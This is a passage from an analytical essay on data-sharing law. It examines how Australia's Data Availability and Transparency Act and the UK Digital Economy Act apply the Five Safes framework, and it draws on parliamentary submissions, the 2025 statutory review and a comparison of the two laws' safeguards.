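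The privacy regulator, the OAIC, was more sympathetic. Its submission on the bill, *Senate Finance and Public Administration Legislation Committee inquiry* (2021), supported the scheme's aims and welcomed the inclusion in the bill of a duty to minimise personal information, which the exposure draft had left to guidance. The OAIC still wanted three firmer rules. Custodians should not share personal information if de-identified information would reasonably be enough. Users should not be able to release output containing personal information, since the people concerned would have had no chance to consent. Every applicant for accreditation should be assessed individually, whereas the bill required the Commissioner to accredit most federal bodies automatically when they applied.

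Two parliamentary committees raised similar concerns, which Markham summarises. The Senate's Scrutiny of Bills Committee asked whether the bill could include a public interest test that prioritised privacy, explain when seeking consent would be impracticable, and set minimum ethics standards for private users. The responsible minister, Stuart Robert, replied that leaving "public interest" undefined would let the law adapt to changing community expectations. This usual argument for principles-based regulation has some force, but it is less persuasive here because the officials who would interpret the phrase work for the same government that wanted more sharing. The Australian Medical Association said the bill had no minimum privacy protection because its principles were "inherently subjective".

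The minister promised further explanatory material. He or she said scheme participants would have to obey the Commissioner's codes, which parliament could strike down, but would only have to consider the Commissioner's guidelines, which parliament could not strike down. Hildenbrand later described the code that adds detail to the principles as beyond parliamentary scrutiny, but by the minister's account that is true only of the guidelines.

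### The conflict with privacy law

Culnane and colleagues made a legal objection as well as technical ones. Under the Privacy Act 1988, an agency may generally use or disclose personal information only for the purpose for which it was collected. Australian Privacy Principle 6 allows other uses on limited grounds, including the person's consent, a related purpose and authorisation by another law, and there are also exceptions for some public-interest research. Culnane and colleagues argue that privacy law has always allowed sharing for a recognised public interest, and that people are wrong to believe it prevents worthwhile sharing.

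They argue that a new test based on the Five Safes is harmful whether it replaces the existing grounds or is added to them. If it replaces them, people lose protection. If both apply, officials have to interpret a second set of vague concepts on top of the first. Hildenbrand gives a British example of the confusion that can follow. The Department for Education believed it was fully complying with the Five Safes while it was breaching privacy law by sharing children's personal information with companies.

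The Australian bill mainly did the first of these. As the OAIC explained, it used the exception for disclosures that another law authorises, so a custodian that satisfied the new scheme would automatically satisfy Principle 6. Salinger Privacy therefore called the scheme a "carve out" from Principle 6, while Hildenbrand writes that the DAT Act does not override the Privacy Act. Both descriptions are accurate, because Principle 6 still applies but the custodian no longer has to show that the new purpose is related to the old one or that a research exception covers it. Salinger Privacy added that people harmed by a disclosure would have little ground for complaint, because the disclosure would have been lawful.

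Even so, Australia may have needed new legislation, because privacy law was not the only obstacle. The minister counted more than 500 secrecy provisions in other laws, and these could forbid a disclosure that Principle 6 allowed. For example, Hildenbrand mentions that childcare and age discrimination laws strictly limit the use of information that agencies hold under them.

The Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights accepted that the bill had a legitimate aim but doubted that a blanket override was proportionate. The minister had told the committee that amending so many provisions would be complex and impractical. The committee replied that complexity did not make a narrower approach less effective. It recommended that parliament consider setting up the sharing scheme and then applying it to one law at a time, so that members could consider childcare records separately from tax records,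 for example. The committee had the better argument on privacy, since parliament had written different secrecy rules for different kinds of information, but the minister had a point about time, because researchers might have waited years for the scheme to reach the laws that mattered to them.

### What the amendments changed

Parliament kept the override but restored some of the protection that the bill had removed. The conditions in section 16B, which required the departments in the rent study to justify sharing without consent, are much closer to the tests in privacy law than to the Five Safes. They address much of the complaint about displacement but less of the complaint about ambiguity, because officials now have to apply the five principles, section 16B and the rest of the Privacy Act.

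| Objection to the bill | Result | What the Act provides |
|---|---|---|
| Companies could become accredited users | Largely met | Only governments and Australian universities qualify |
| Custodians could share personal information when de-identified data would do | Largely met for policy and research | Without consent, the project must be unable to proceed without the personal information |
| Users could release output containing personal information | Met in a different way | Release requires the person's consent |
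| Federal bodies would receive automatic accreditation | Partly met | The minister accredits them, not the independent Commissioner |
| People affected by sharing had no complaints process | Partly met | The Act provides for "general complaints" as well as complaints between participants |
| Independent ethics review was optional | Not met | Ethics processes apply "as appropriate in the circumstances" |
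| The scheme overrode every secrecy law at once | Not met | The override remains, although regulations can exempt particular laws |
| The principles were subjective and created no technical barrier | Not met | Participants judge whether they have appropriately mitigated the risks |

The exclusion of companies was probably the most important change, because it removed the recipients with the strongest commercial reasons to misuse the data. Foreign organisations cannot be accredited users either, and nobody may store or open shared personal information outside Australia. But companies can still have a role. An agency or university can bring in a company to use shared data under an "approved contract", and the Act's penalties extend to that company. The Act also lets an accredited user give outsiders access to its output, if the agreement permits this and the other conditions are met.

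Some of the amendments work like the "red lines" on combinations of controls that critics of offsetting might want. For policy and research projects, section 16B accepts "controlled access" as one of the circumstances that can justify sharing personal information without consent. An accredited provider must run the access system, name the individuals who will use it, ensure they have suitable experience or training, and put controls in place against identification. A custodian that relies on this provision therefore cannot use well-trained users to compensate for a weak system, or the reverse. However, custodians can often rely on a different circumstance, so the Act does not make this combination compulsory.

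Hildenbrand says that parliamentary scrutiny "did not secure major changes" on issues such as consent and de-identification. This is fair of the Scrutiny of Bills Committee's exchange with the minister in 2021, which mostly produced extra explanation, but it understates the changes made in 2022. The criticism is accurate for section 16, where parliament kept a test that depends on the participants' own judgement. The new conditions restrict who may enter the scheme and why, but within an approved project a custodian can still offset people, setting, data and output against one another. The dishonest user imagined by Culnane and colleagues would do the damage at this stage.

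Parliament also required periodic reviews and gave the scheme an end date, which is 1 April 2027 according to the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act* (2026). The review recommends keeping the Act with significant amendments, as Carroll reports in *The future of the Data Availability and Transparency Act*. Although the end date does not protect anyone's records in the meantime, it means that the government has to persuade parliament again, with evidence of how the scheme has worked.

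### Reasonable steps

Hildenbrand compares the Act with Australian Privacy Principle 11, which requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to protect the personal information it holds from misuse, loss and unauthorised access. The OAIC has clarified what "reasonable steps" means by investigating individual breaches, although the phrase sounds as vague as anything in the Five Safes.

Sony and the marketing company Epsilon suffered breaches in 2011, but the regulator found that both had taken reasonable steps, partly because they followed an international security standard or rules based on it. Ashley Madison, a dating website, had safeguards but fell short because it lacked a coherent security policy, proper risk management and adequate staff training. The Australian Red Cross Blood Service also fell short, after a contractor accidentally put personal information on the internet. Its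 own security was adequate, but its contract did not clearly set out what the contractor had to do, and it had no arrangements for checking that the contractor did it.

Hildenbrand uses these cases to list what the regulator expects: security policies that staff carry out and monitor, clear duties for contractors, deletion of unneeded data, staff training, and audits. Following an independent security standard also helps. The Five Safes framework does not specifically require most of these measures, so a custodian could work through all five dimensions and still fall below the legal standard.

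The gap should not matter in law, because Principle 11 still applies to data shared under the DAT Act and the setting principle separately requires "reasonable security standards". Hildenbrand's concern is that the Act is complicated, and in practice busy officials may assume that dealing with its five principles is all the law requires.

The evidence comes from four standard agreements that Australian governments have used. The National Data Commissioner's 2022 template, since replaced, called for the parties to describe the physical and computer environment that would hold the data, but it had no instruction to reject even an entirely unsuitable one. The Australian Capital Territory based its template on this one. South Australia's form has a box for whether the likelihood of accidental disclosure is low, but no guidance that the agency must add controls if an official ticks "no".

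Victoria's agreement is much stronger. It requires the parties to comply with the state's data security standards, complete a security risk assessment and destroy data they no longer need. But it only suggests that the parties record any audit arrangements and does not require them to have any. None of the four agreements requires staff training in privacy and security or makes the recipient responsible for its subcontractors.

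These templates show that officials can complete the paperwork for a badly protected project, as the framework's critics had predicted, but not how often this happens. Hildenbrand identifies no breach under the DAT Act, and a careful custodian could add stricter terms to any of the forms. The comparison with Victoria also suggests that much of the weakness lies in the agreements and could be corrected there.

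Hildenbrand proposes that data-sharing agreements require the recipient to have working security policies, train its staff, delete data on time, control its subcontractors, submit to audits and, where feasible, follow an independent security standard. A breach of most of these requirements would be clear, unlike a breach of a duty to provide an "appropriately controlled environment". Custodians could add them to agreements without waiting for parliament to amend the Act.

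## What happened when the Australian Act was used

Better contract terms would have affected very few projects. By November 2025, more than three and a half years after the DAT Act came into force, the Commissioner had registered eight data sharing agreements. All eight were between federal bodies and helped build a single collection of linked records, the National Disability Data Asset.

The count comes from the first of the reviews that parliament had required. In March 2025, the finance minister appointed the economist Stephen King to lead it. His conclusions appear in the Department of Finance's *Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025), dated 11 November 2025, which the minister tabled in parliament on 3 March 2026. The first finding is that the Act "has not achieved its objectives".

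### How King reviewed the Act

King published an issues paper in April 2025, received 62 public submissions and held 26 meetings. Draft findings in July drew another 25 submissions. Federal and state agencies, universities, research institutes, companies and individuals took part. The evidence is therefore mostly what custodians and would-be users said about their experience, along with King's own analysis of the statute. Under the terms of reference, King had to assess whether the Act had made data more available and reduced the barriers to sharing. The terms did not require a test of the Act's safeguards against a dishonest user.

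King had links to bodies that want more data sharing. The Department of Finance's briefing note *Data Availability and Transparency (DAT) Act* (2026) describes King as a member of the Productivity Commission and a professor at Monash University. The Commission had proposed the legislation, and Monash complained to the review about access to data. These links are no reason to dismiss the findings, which harshly criticise a law that the Commission inspired.

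Few people defended the Act's record. The Business Council of Australia (2025), which represents large companies, was less critical than King. It thought the Act had advanced its objects, but with limited impact. The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (2025), took the eight agreements as a sign that something was stopping agencies from using the Act, and asked the review to find out what.

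### Eight agreements and eleven thousand

| Measure | Figure | Date | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements registered under the Act | 8 | November 2025 | All for one data asset |
| Data assets created under the Act | 1 | August 2024 | Others exist under older laws |
| Agreements outside the Act | Over 11,000 | June 2024 | Informal, optional survey of 19 federal agencies |
| Organisations accredited | 40 | 30 September 2025 | Includes users and service providers |
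| Requests under the Act on the Commissioner's online platform | 37 | 30 September 2025 | Counts requests, not approvals |
| Complaints about sharing under the Act | 0 | 30 September 2025 | Very little sharing to complain about |

The contrast between 8 and 11,000 does not mean that agencies rejected the Act 11,000 times. Some of the other agreements may be older than the Act. Agencies also share data for purposes the Act does not allow, such as checking compliance with the law. One agreement can cover a single table or a continuing flow of records about millions of people, so the number of agreements is a poor measure of how much data agencies share.

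King reports that custodians had agreed only to the requests for the disability asset. The agencies building that asset had decided to stop using the Act for it, partly because they found the Act so difficult.

The Department of Finance counted 39 requests under the Act up to 31 March 2026, only two more than six months earlier. It says that these and 25 other requests made through the same platform had led to 27 instances of data sharing, but it does not say how many of those were under the Act.

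### Why custodians stayed away

Accreditation does not give an organisation a right to data. Where several custodians control a dataset, any of them can veto a request. King found that custodians often declined requests without a clear justification, even for de-identified data. Monash told the review that its researchers had waited three months on a few requests under the Act before agencies asked them to start again under a different process. Agencies had also refused to use the university's secure research environment, although the Commissioner had accredited it.

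Custodians had reasons to be cautious. Researchers and the public benefit from a successful project, while the custodian does much of the work of sharing and may be blamed if the project goes badly. King thought agencies had become more risk-averse since 2017 because of large data breaches and the royal commission into Robodebt. Many agencies also had older laws and procedures that their staff knew well. The federal health department said that arrangements it had developed over decades were still more efficient than the Act.

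The rules on who may take part also excluded some promising projects. GenV, a study of Victorian children born between 2021 and 2023 and their parents, has consent from nearly 125,000 people to link their data, including their Medicare records. But the Murdoch Children's Research Institute, which leads the study, cannot become an accredited user because it is not a government body or university. It has to apply to each custodian separately, and an application often takes around six months. When parliament excluded companies in 2022, it excluded independent medical institutes as well as the advertisers and data brokers that critics feared.

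### Loose principles inside rigid rules

King attributed the low use mainly to the Act being "overly prescriptive". Earlier critics, including Culnane and Rubinstein and Salinger Privacy, had complained that its data sharing principles were too vague to constrain anyone. Both criticisms can be right, because the earlier critics were describing the test of whether sharing is safe enough, while King was describing everything else an official has to do before sharing.

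According to an appendix to King's report, the Act runs to 34,608 words, about seven times the length of South Australia's data-sharing law, and a sharing agreement is subject to just under 70 requirements spread across the Act and two codes. Many apply only to certain projects, but officials have to read them all to find out which.

The appendix works through section 16B, which sets four conditions for sharing personal information without consent in a project like the rent study. A research team can meet the last condition in four ways. If the team relies on the difficulty of seeking consent, two more requirements apply, and the code adds further matters to consider. In one subsection, 48 words separate the opening "If" from the rule. Elsewhere, a provision on who controls a project's output refers to a second provision, which refers back to the first.

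The data sharing principles add paperwork without settling whether the sharing is safe. Section 16 states each principle, the code lists further considerations, and section 19 requires the parties to write down how they will apply it. Officials therefore deal with the same question in three places, none of which sets a limit on risk. King similarly says that the Five Safes are "embedded within" a rules-based approach and do not work as true principles.

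However, the appendix also shows that some of the rigid rules are safety standards rather than paperwork. One rule bans overseas storage and access for projects that involve personal information, and a custodian can clearly breach it. King considers the ban excessive because it covers even highly aggregated results and is hard to reconcile with the permission to publish output on the internet, where anyone abroad can read it. The Act thus has definite standards for who may receive data, for what purposes and in which country, but it does not define how much risk of re-identification or misuse is acceptable once a project has met them.

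Much of the rigidity dates from the 2022 amendments. King says the original bill was meant to be based on principles, and that the provisions parliament added later, including section 16B, are among the most complex in the Act. Parliament responded to critics by adding rules around the central test, but did not make the test itself more definite.

The two faults may also have made each other worse. King thought the Act's civil and criminal penalties had strengthened the impression that sharing is dangerous. An official who has to decide what is "appropriate" under an Act that carries penalties has good reason to use an older law or refuse to share the data.

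The Five Safes alone cannot explain why the DAT Act has been used so little. The ABS also uses the framework, but King notes that it shares data under a legal instrument of only 2,362 words, less than one-fourteenth the length of the Act.

### What King would change

King would keep the data sharing principles because stakeholders generally agreed that the Five Safes was an appropriate way to assess and reduce risk. Their agreement is useful evidence that agencies and researchers can work with the framework, but weaker evidence that it protects people, because most of those consulted hold data or want to use it.

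Recommendation 2 is to rewrite the rest of the Act around principles. The Act would state the intended outcomes, and codes and guidance would supply the detail. Long sharing agreements would no longer be the main way to authorise a project. The parties would have to document what they had agreed and tell the public enough about it, and the Commissioner would provide templates.

King would also bring the Act's privacy protections into line with the Privacy Act where they now go further than that law requires. This could remove much of section 16B, undoing some of what the critics won in 2022. But it would tie sharing more closely to ordinary privacy law, as Culnane and colleagues wanted, although the Act would still override secrecy laws.

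King anticipates the objection that principles give custodians no certainty about how to share data safely, and replies that no statute can foresee every case and that added detail tends to obscure the outcome parliament wants. King prefers practical guidance with checklists and worked examples, like a British code on data sharing. This would make the law easier to read, but it would make decisions easier to check only if the guidance contained conditions that a project could fail.

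King declined to include one such condition, a recorded measure of re-identification risk in every project, which the Australian Computer Society had requested. King accepted in a footnote that a number might suit some circumstances, but thought principles were more flexible because a number would not suit them all. That is a good reason not to require a number when the shared records carry names, but a rule that applied only when a custodian releases de-identified records would meet King's objection. The footnote does not discuss such a rule.

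The Australian Computer Society strongly supported the draft findings. It wanted light controls for low-risk sharing and much more rigorous ones for high-risk sharing. But a custodian can apply that rule only if it can tell low-risk from high-risk sharing.

Recommendation 3 is that custodians should share data by default and refuse only when refusal is reasonable. King suggests that they consider the applicant's accreditation, the sensitivity of the data, ways to reduce the risk, the cost to the custodian and any deadline for the applicant's funding. An applicant who was refused could appeal to a senior official and then to the Commissioner. As a last resort, a minister might order the sharing. The Australian Academy of Science's *Submission—Statutory Review of the Data Availability and Transparency Act 2022* (2025) also asked the government to make major data-holding agencies take part in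 the scheme.

Recommendation 3 would make the missing standard matter more. At present, a custodian that feels uneasy about a project can simply refuse it. Under the recommendation, it would have to show that the refusal was reasonable, which may mean arguing about how much risk is too much. None of King's suggested considerations sets a limit. The Commissioner's rulings might gradually supply one, as the privacy regulator's investigations did for "reasonable steps". But applicants could use the new appeal to challenge refusals, while the people in the records could not use it to challenge approvals, so the rulings would tend to show when custodians had been too cautious rather than too lax.

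King also proposes a "safe harbour" that would protect custodians from liability if they had taken certain steps. This might lead to firmer standards, because custodians could rely on the protection only if the steps were clear enough for them to know whether they had complied.

### The case for abandoning the framework

Electronic Frontiers Australia (2025), a digital rights group, asked the government to abandon the Five Safes. It called them "rudimentary at best" and said the framework encouraged officials to tick boxes. It also objected that accredited organisations did not have to follow any particular security standard, and predicted that their practices would vary. The group relied on the critique by Culnane and colleagues, and argued that renaming the five dimensions as data sharing principles had changed nothing.

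Electronic Frontiers Australia wanted privacy and risk experts to help develop a "more robust" framework but did not describe one, so it is hard to judge whether the replacement would do better, especially since it would also have to define an acceptable risk. Its smaller proposals are more useful. It asked the Commissioner to publish the de-identification methods that the office recommends or requires, along with anonymised notes on complaints and the findings of investigations. It pointed to a registered agreement on disability data from Tasmania that did not give enough detail about which data the parties would share or how they would de-identify it. Outsiders need those details to test the parties' belief that the data are safe, the way the Melbourne researchers tested the Medicare release.

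Electronic Frontiers Australia also wanted a clearer public interest test that weighed benefits against privacy and other rights. King replied that a list of what does and does not serve the public interest would miss worthwhile projects. But the group had mainly asked for a balancing test, which can name the interests to weigh without deciding any case in advance.

Electronic Frontiers Australia argued that the National Data Commissioner should not both promote data sharing and enforce the rules on it. It wanted to move enforcement to the Information Commissioner, who already regulates privacy. King saw the tension less as a conflict of interest than as a question of how the office should divide its attention and resources.

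The history of the office supports the critics. The original bill gave the Commissioner an advocacy function, and King records that an education and support function replaced it because advocacy might conflict with the regulatory role. In its comments on the draft findings, the Office of the National Data Commissioner (2025) said the government had originally wanted the Commissioner to be a "champion". King also opposed moving the role into a government department because the department would then be regulating itself, so the review does take conflicts of interest seriously elsewhere.

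King's Recommendation 4 would separate some of the functions. Other agencies would take over general training in data handling, and the Information Commissioner would be responsible where personal information was involved. But the National Data Commissioner would help applicants write requests, mediate between them and custodians, and review refusals, while keeping some powers to investigate misuse. An office that has pressed a custodian to share data may be reluctant to find later that the sharing was a mistake. Combining the roles has a practical benefit, since staff who help design a project can spot weak controls early. Electronic Frontiers Australia still has the better argument about investigations, because another body could carry them out without making it harder to get help with a request.

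### What low use shows about safety

Nobody had complained about sharing under the Act by September 2025, but this is very weak evidence that the safeguards work. Even if each of the eight agreements were an independent test and someone would have noticed any misuse, finding no misuse in eight agreements would be consistent, at the usual 95 per cent limit, with a true misuse rate as high as 31 per cent, because 0.69⁸ is about 0.05. The actual evidence is weaker than this because all eight agreements concerned the same asset, and people whose data is quietly misused may never find out.

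The agreements also did not test the critics' main scenario, a dishonest outside user. Every party was a federal body, and no university had received data under the Act.

Low use does not show that the safeguards are bad, either. Custodians avoided the Act because it was complex, it was voluntary, and they had alternatives. King does not report that any of them left because of a leak. Some refusals may have stopped dangerous projects and others safe ones, but the totals do not separate the two.

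Although the Act was little used, agencies went on sharing data under thousands of other agreements, which have no central register and fall outside the Commissioner's enforcement powers. King warns that some of these arrangements increase the risk of a breach, because custodians place copies of the same data in several secure research environments. A law that imposes strict conditions may therefore do little to improve safety if custodians can avoid them by using another law.

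### The 2027 deadline

The Act will lapse on 1 April 2027 unless parliament intervenes. King regards the first three recommendations as essential. The first is to keep the Act, provided parliament amends it to create a clear route for sharing data. If the three are not adopted, King would let the Act's authorisation scheme lapse. According to the report, parliament might have to extend the Act while it considers the amendments.

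In May 2026 the Department of Finance said a government response was "under development". The Office of the National Data Commissioner also says on its web page *Statutory review of the DAT Act* that the government is considering its response. Neither source mentions an amending bill or an extension.

In *Privacy Reform*, the Attorney-General's Department invited comments until 18 September 2026 on a draft Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill. King had advised the government to coordinate any extra privacy protections in the DAT Act with changes to the Privacy Act, so the draft could affect a rewritten scheme. However, the draft is not a response to the review and would not by itself keep the DAT Act in force.

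If the Act lapses, most federal data sharing will continue under the laws that agencies already prefer. The main loss would be accreditation, which custodians and users told King had improved how organisations manage data. The Five Safes would remain in use in the ABS's DataLab and in South Australia's legislation.

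## How the UK Digital Economy Act uses the framework

Researchers have used the British law far more than the Australian one. The UK Statistics Authority's *Digital Economy Act 2017 – Consultation Regarding Proposed Changes to Research Accreditation Criteria* (2026) reports more than 6,400 accredited researchers, 12 accredited processing environments and nearly 1,300 accredited projects. The comparison with Australia's eight agreements is rough, because a project and an agreement are different units, but the British total shows that a law with firm conditions can still attract researchers.

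Sections 64 to 73 of the DEA set out the research power. None of them mentions the Five Safes, but the UK Statistics Authority, which regulates access, describes it as "modelled on the Five Safes framework" in its *Research Accreditation Framework Frequently Asked Questions*. Parliament departed from the framework in one important way, by setting six conditions in section 64 for sharing personal information and requiring all six to hold.

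### The six conditions

Section 64 lets a public authority give information it holds to someone else for research. The conditions apply only to personal information, but the *Digital Economy Act 2017* defines this to include information about companies, so a firm's accounts get the same protection as a person's tax record. The conditions are:

1. If the information identifies anyone, somebody must first process it so that it does not state who the person is and it is "not reasonably likely" that anyone will work this out, even with the help of other information.
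2. Everyone who processes the information must take reasonable steps to minimise accidental disclosure of people's identities and to prevent deliberate disclosure.
3. Only the public authority or one of these processors may pass the information to the researchers.
4. The UK Statistics Authority must have accredited the research.
5. The Authority must also have accredited everyone who processes, receives or uses the information.
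6. Everyone who discloses or processes the information must have regard to the Authority's code of practice.

Suppose a university team wants to know whether help with rent affects people's later earnings. One public body holds the rent records and another holds the tax records. Both can send names and dates of birth to an accredited processor, because the Act lets identified records move between bodies preparing them for research. The processor matches the records, removes the names and gives the researchers access to the result.

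The team in the earlier Australian example, which wanted to study rent and antidepressants, would get its rent data under the Act but would need another legal route to the prescription records. Section 65 excludes information that public bodies hold in connection with health services or adult social care.

A disclosure that meets the conditions does not breach any duty of confidence or most other legal restrictions. It must still comply with data protection law, so Culnane and colleagues' complaint that a test based on the Five Safes displaces privacy law is much weaker in Britain than in Australia.

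As in Australia, nobody has to share data. *IDG55450*, internal guidance from the tax authority HMRC, calls the legislation permissive and tells staff to consider the cost of a disclosure even when the law allows it.

### Which dimensions the Act covers

The table matches the five dimensions to the Act itself and to the code and accreditation criteria that the Authority issues under it.

| Dimension | In the Act | In the code and criteria |
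|---|---|---|
| Projects | Accredited research, which must be in the public interest | A list of qualifying benefits; ethical standards; open publication of results |
| People | Accreditation of every processor, recipient and user | A relevant degree or research experience; training; a signed declaration |
| Settings | Accredited processors who take reasonable steps against disclosure | Government security standards; a policy for the secure environment; audits |
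| Data | No stated identities, and identification not reasonably likely | No more data than the research requires |
| Outputs | No separate condition, although disclosing identifying information can be a crime | Disclosure control before researchers keep or publish results |

Green and Ritchie, by contrast, say that the Act created an accreditation process for projects, people, settings and outputs. They describe safe data as "effectively the residual", meaning whatever level of detail the other four controls make acceptable.

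The statute does not support this as a description of the legal conditions, because its text makes outputs look more like the residual than data. De-identification is the first condition in section 64, and a public authority cannot waive it for researchers, however good the other controls are. The Act does not provide for accrediting outputs. Its nearest provision is for accrediting people who review research before publication, whom the Authority's code treats as peer reviewers.

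Their description better fits decisions about protection beyond the legal minimum. Once the names are gone and identification is unlikely, a processor can decide how much geographic or occupational detail to keep after it knows who will use the file and where. The Act's wording suggests that the setting can even affect whether the file meets the minimum. The first condition concerns whether someone's identity *will* be deduced, while the Act elsewhere defines identifying information more widely, as information from which an identity *can* be deduced. A file may therefore meet the first condition even if a determined person could identify someone in it, as long as nobody with access is reasonably likely to do so.

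The Authority obscures this difference in its frequently asked questions. Its summary of safe data says that accredited environments process data so that it "cannot be used to identify an individual", which is a stronger guarantee than the Act gives.

### How much offsetting remains

There are two ways to combine the dimensions. If a custodian makes one overall judgement, it shares the data when

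*F*(projects, people, settings, data, outputs) ≥ *T*,

where *F* stands for the combined level of control and *T* for the level the custodian wants. This allows offsetting. If the law instead sets separate minimums, the custodian shares only when

projects ≥ *m*₁ and people ≥ *m*₂ and settings ≥ *m*₃, and so on.

Nobody can measure these quantities, but the difference matters in practice. The Australian test of whether the risks are mitigated "when viewed as a whole" is of the first kind, while the DEA is mostly of the second. The Act forbids the crude trades that worried critics of offsetting most. A public authority cannot admit an unaccredited professor because the computer system is excellent, or leave names in a file because the study might save lives. Nor can a project that the Authority has refused to accredit go ahead because the environment is secure.

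Subtler trade-offs between the data and the setting are still possible. Suppose that 500 people in a file of 100,000 have a unique combination of occupation and district. If the file were on the internet, anyone with a professional directory could try to match all 500. In an environment that blocks outside files, a researcher would have to look people up one at a time. The processor might decide that identification is not reasonably likely there and leave occupation and district in the file. In the notation above, the minimum for data then depends on the setting.

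This is offsetting within a single condition, and it has the weakness that Culnane and colleagues described. A researcher who works remotely can open the directory on a second device, so the setting reduces the chance of identification less than the processor assumed. The Act does not specify which other information the processor must consider, or how unlikely identification must be.

The second condition also allows balancing, because steps that are "reasonable" for a sensitive file may be unnecessary for a less sensitive one. A public authority has to meet six separate conditions, but two of them depend on judgements about risk that the Act does not quantify.

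The Act requires the UK Statistics Authority to check that anyone who processes data for disclosure is a "fit and proper person", but sets no such test of honesty for the researchers who will use the data. The Authority's *Research Code of Practice and Accreditation Criteria* (2018) only partly fills this gap. A researcher needs a degree with a significant amount of mathematics or statistics, or three years of quantitative research experience, and must also take any training the Authority requires, sign a declaration and appear on a public register. These checks should reduce mistakes, and the public register may discourage some people from breaking the rules, but they are poor tests of whether a qualified researcher intends to misuse the data.

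### What the Authority decides

Parliament set the conditions but left most of the standards to the Authority. The Act requires the Authority to publish accreditation criteria, but the only two it specifies are that processors must be fit and proper and that research must be in the public interest.

The framework's legal force also varies. Accreditation is compulsory, so an applicant who fails a criterion can be kept out of the scheme. But people only have to "have regard to" the code, meaning they must take it seriously, though they may depart from it if they have reasons to. They can lose accreditation if they fail to have regard to it.

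The code contains seven principles on confidentiality, transparency, ethics and law, public interest, proportionality, accreditation, and retention. The confidentiality principle comes closer to a threat model than anything in the Five Safes. Under it, everyone using the power should identify privacy and security risks and review their safeguards as technology changes. But a processor could follow this principle without naming any attacker, and the safeguards need only be proportionate to the sensitivity of the data.

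The criteria are firmer for processors. They must comply with UK law, meet the government's security standards for the kind of data they hold, keep a list of trained staff and consent to audits. They must also have policies on five subjects, including de-identification and confidentiality breaches. Accreditation lasts for up to five years, with reassessments during that time. The UK Data Service (2025), for example, is accredited until 31 March 2030, subject to annual reviews.

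When the government consulted on a draft in 2017, the Royal Statistical Society objected that it listed the required policies without making clear what standards they had to meet (*RSS response to Digital Economy Act 2017 Consultation*, 2017). "Processors could have policies that say nothing", the Society warned. It also asked what the draft meant by "appropriate" agreements and the "highest ethical standards". Culnane and colleagues later made much the same complaint about the framework.

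The government replied in the Cabinet Office's *Digital Economy Act, Part 5* (2018). Nine of the 12 respondents on the research code found it clear, but 10 of the 11 who answered a later question thought something was missing or needed more detail. The government added links to the security standards and cited the ethical principles of the National Statistician's Data Ethics Advisory Committee as an example. It left other operational detail to the Authority's guidance so that the documents would stay "principle-based, and future-proofed". The final code refers to "appropriate" ethical standards instead of the "highest" ones.

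That reply is reasonable on security, where a standard written into a code can quickly go out of date. It is less convincing on the policies. The final criteria require documents that satisfy the Authority, so the Authority can reject an empty policy, but outsiders cannot tell from the criteria what a good one contains.

About five years after the Act passed, the UK Statistics Authority supplied some of the missing detail. In *The DEA data capability framework is changing*, it announced more numerous and more specific controls for processors, with assessments based on tangible evidence. It also assesses processors against the controls in ISO 27001. Processors that show their practices are mature are audited less often. This is a sensible use of auditors' time, but it is also a kind of offsetting, because a good past record makes up for less checking now.

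### Crimes and lesser penalties

Section 66 makes it a crime for a person to disclose identifying information received under the research power if they know the disclosure is unlawful or are reckless about whether it is. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The ban uses the wider test of whether an identity can be deduced, so it still protects people whose records met the first condition but who could be identified with enough effort.

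Many exceptions allow disclosure, including to prevent crime or anti-social behaviour, for legal proceedings, for journalism in the public interest, or with the consent of the person concerned. Tax records have stricter rules. The tax authority must consent to any disclosure except those to the researchers and reviewers. For these records, prosecutors also do not have to prove that the accused knew the disclosure was wrong. Instead, the accused must prove a reasonable belief that it was lawful or that the information was already lawfully public.

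The section 66 offence covers disclosing information, not looking it up, so a researcher who finds a neighbour's earnings in a linked file and tells nobody has not committed it. The separate offence of re-identification in the Data Protection Act 2018 may apply. An accredited researcher who uses the file for an unapproved study commits no offence under the research chapter unless the study involves an unlawful disclosure. The researcher could still lose accreditation, which may be the more realistic threat, since prosecutions of researchers appear to be very rare.

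### The British and Australian laws compared

| Question | DEA research power | DAT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The data owner agrees to share, and the UK Statistics Authority accredits the research, the researchers and the processors | Organisations need accreditation, but the custodian, the user and any intermediary judge the project themselves |
| What is fixed? | De-identification, accreditation and a public interest test | Accredited organisations, permitted purposes, privacy conditions and a registered agreement |
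| What may be balanced? | Detail against the setting, and security against sensitivity | All five principles, so long as the whole mitigates the risks appropriately |
| What follows a breach? | Up to two years in prison for disclosing identifying information; loss of accreditation | Up to five years for reckless unauthorised sharing; offences for unauthorised use as well |

The most important difference, shown in the first row, is that each British project needs approval from a body that is not asking for the data, whereas an Australian project can go ahead when everyone taking part is satisfied with it. An outside regulator is more likely to notice when a custodian has convinced itself that a weak arrangement is adequate.

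However, the British regulator, the UK Statistics Authority, is not completely detached from the activities it regulates. Its executive office, the Office for National Statistics, holds data and runs services for researchers. The code commits the Authority to making decisions free of organisational interests, and a Research Accreditation Panel oversees those decisions. Rejected applicants can appeal only to the Authority.

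The two laws also use the framework for different purposes. Australia applies the same five principles to research and the delivery of government services. Britain applies the framework to research on de-identified records, which is close to what Ritchie designed it for. Separate chapters of the DEA, with their own codes, cover public services, debt and fraud, where agencies need to identify the people in the records. Salinger Privacy's objection to using the framework for named records therefore does not apply to the British research power.

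The drawback is that the law is narrower. The DEA research power does not cover health records, and an agency cannot use it to fill in someone's form. Australia's penalties are also broader, covering the misuse of shared data as well as its disclosure.

### What critics of the bill were attacking

Part 5 of the bill was controversial, but most of the criticism concerned those other chapters. The House of Lords Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee, which examines ministers' powers, published its *13th Report* in January 2017. According to *Lords Committee slams data sharing powers in Digital Economy Bill*, by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, the committee objected to "almost untrammeled" powers for ministers to decide who could share data for public services, fraud and debt, and for which purposes. It thought the bill itself should specify both. It also warned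 that agencies could obtain data to help people and then use it to prosecute them.

None of this was about offsetting or the Five Safes. The research chapter has similar exceptions for crime, but they are less alarming because the researchers do not receive names.

The committee also wanted parliament to approve the codes of practice, and the Act as passed did require this for research. Both Houses had to approve the first research code, and either House can block a revised one. The privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), had also pressed for changes. In March 2017 it welcomed government amendments that referred to its codes on privacy impact assessments and privacy notices (ICO, 2017). Section 70 now obliges anyone who discloses information for research to have regard to ICO codes on both subjects.

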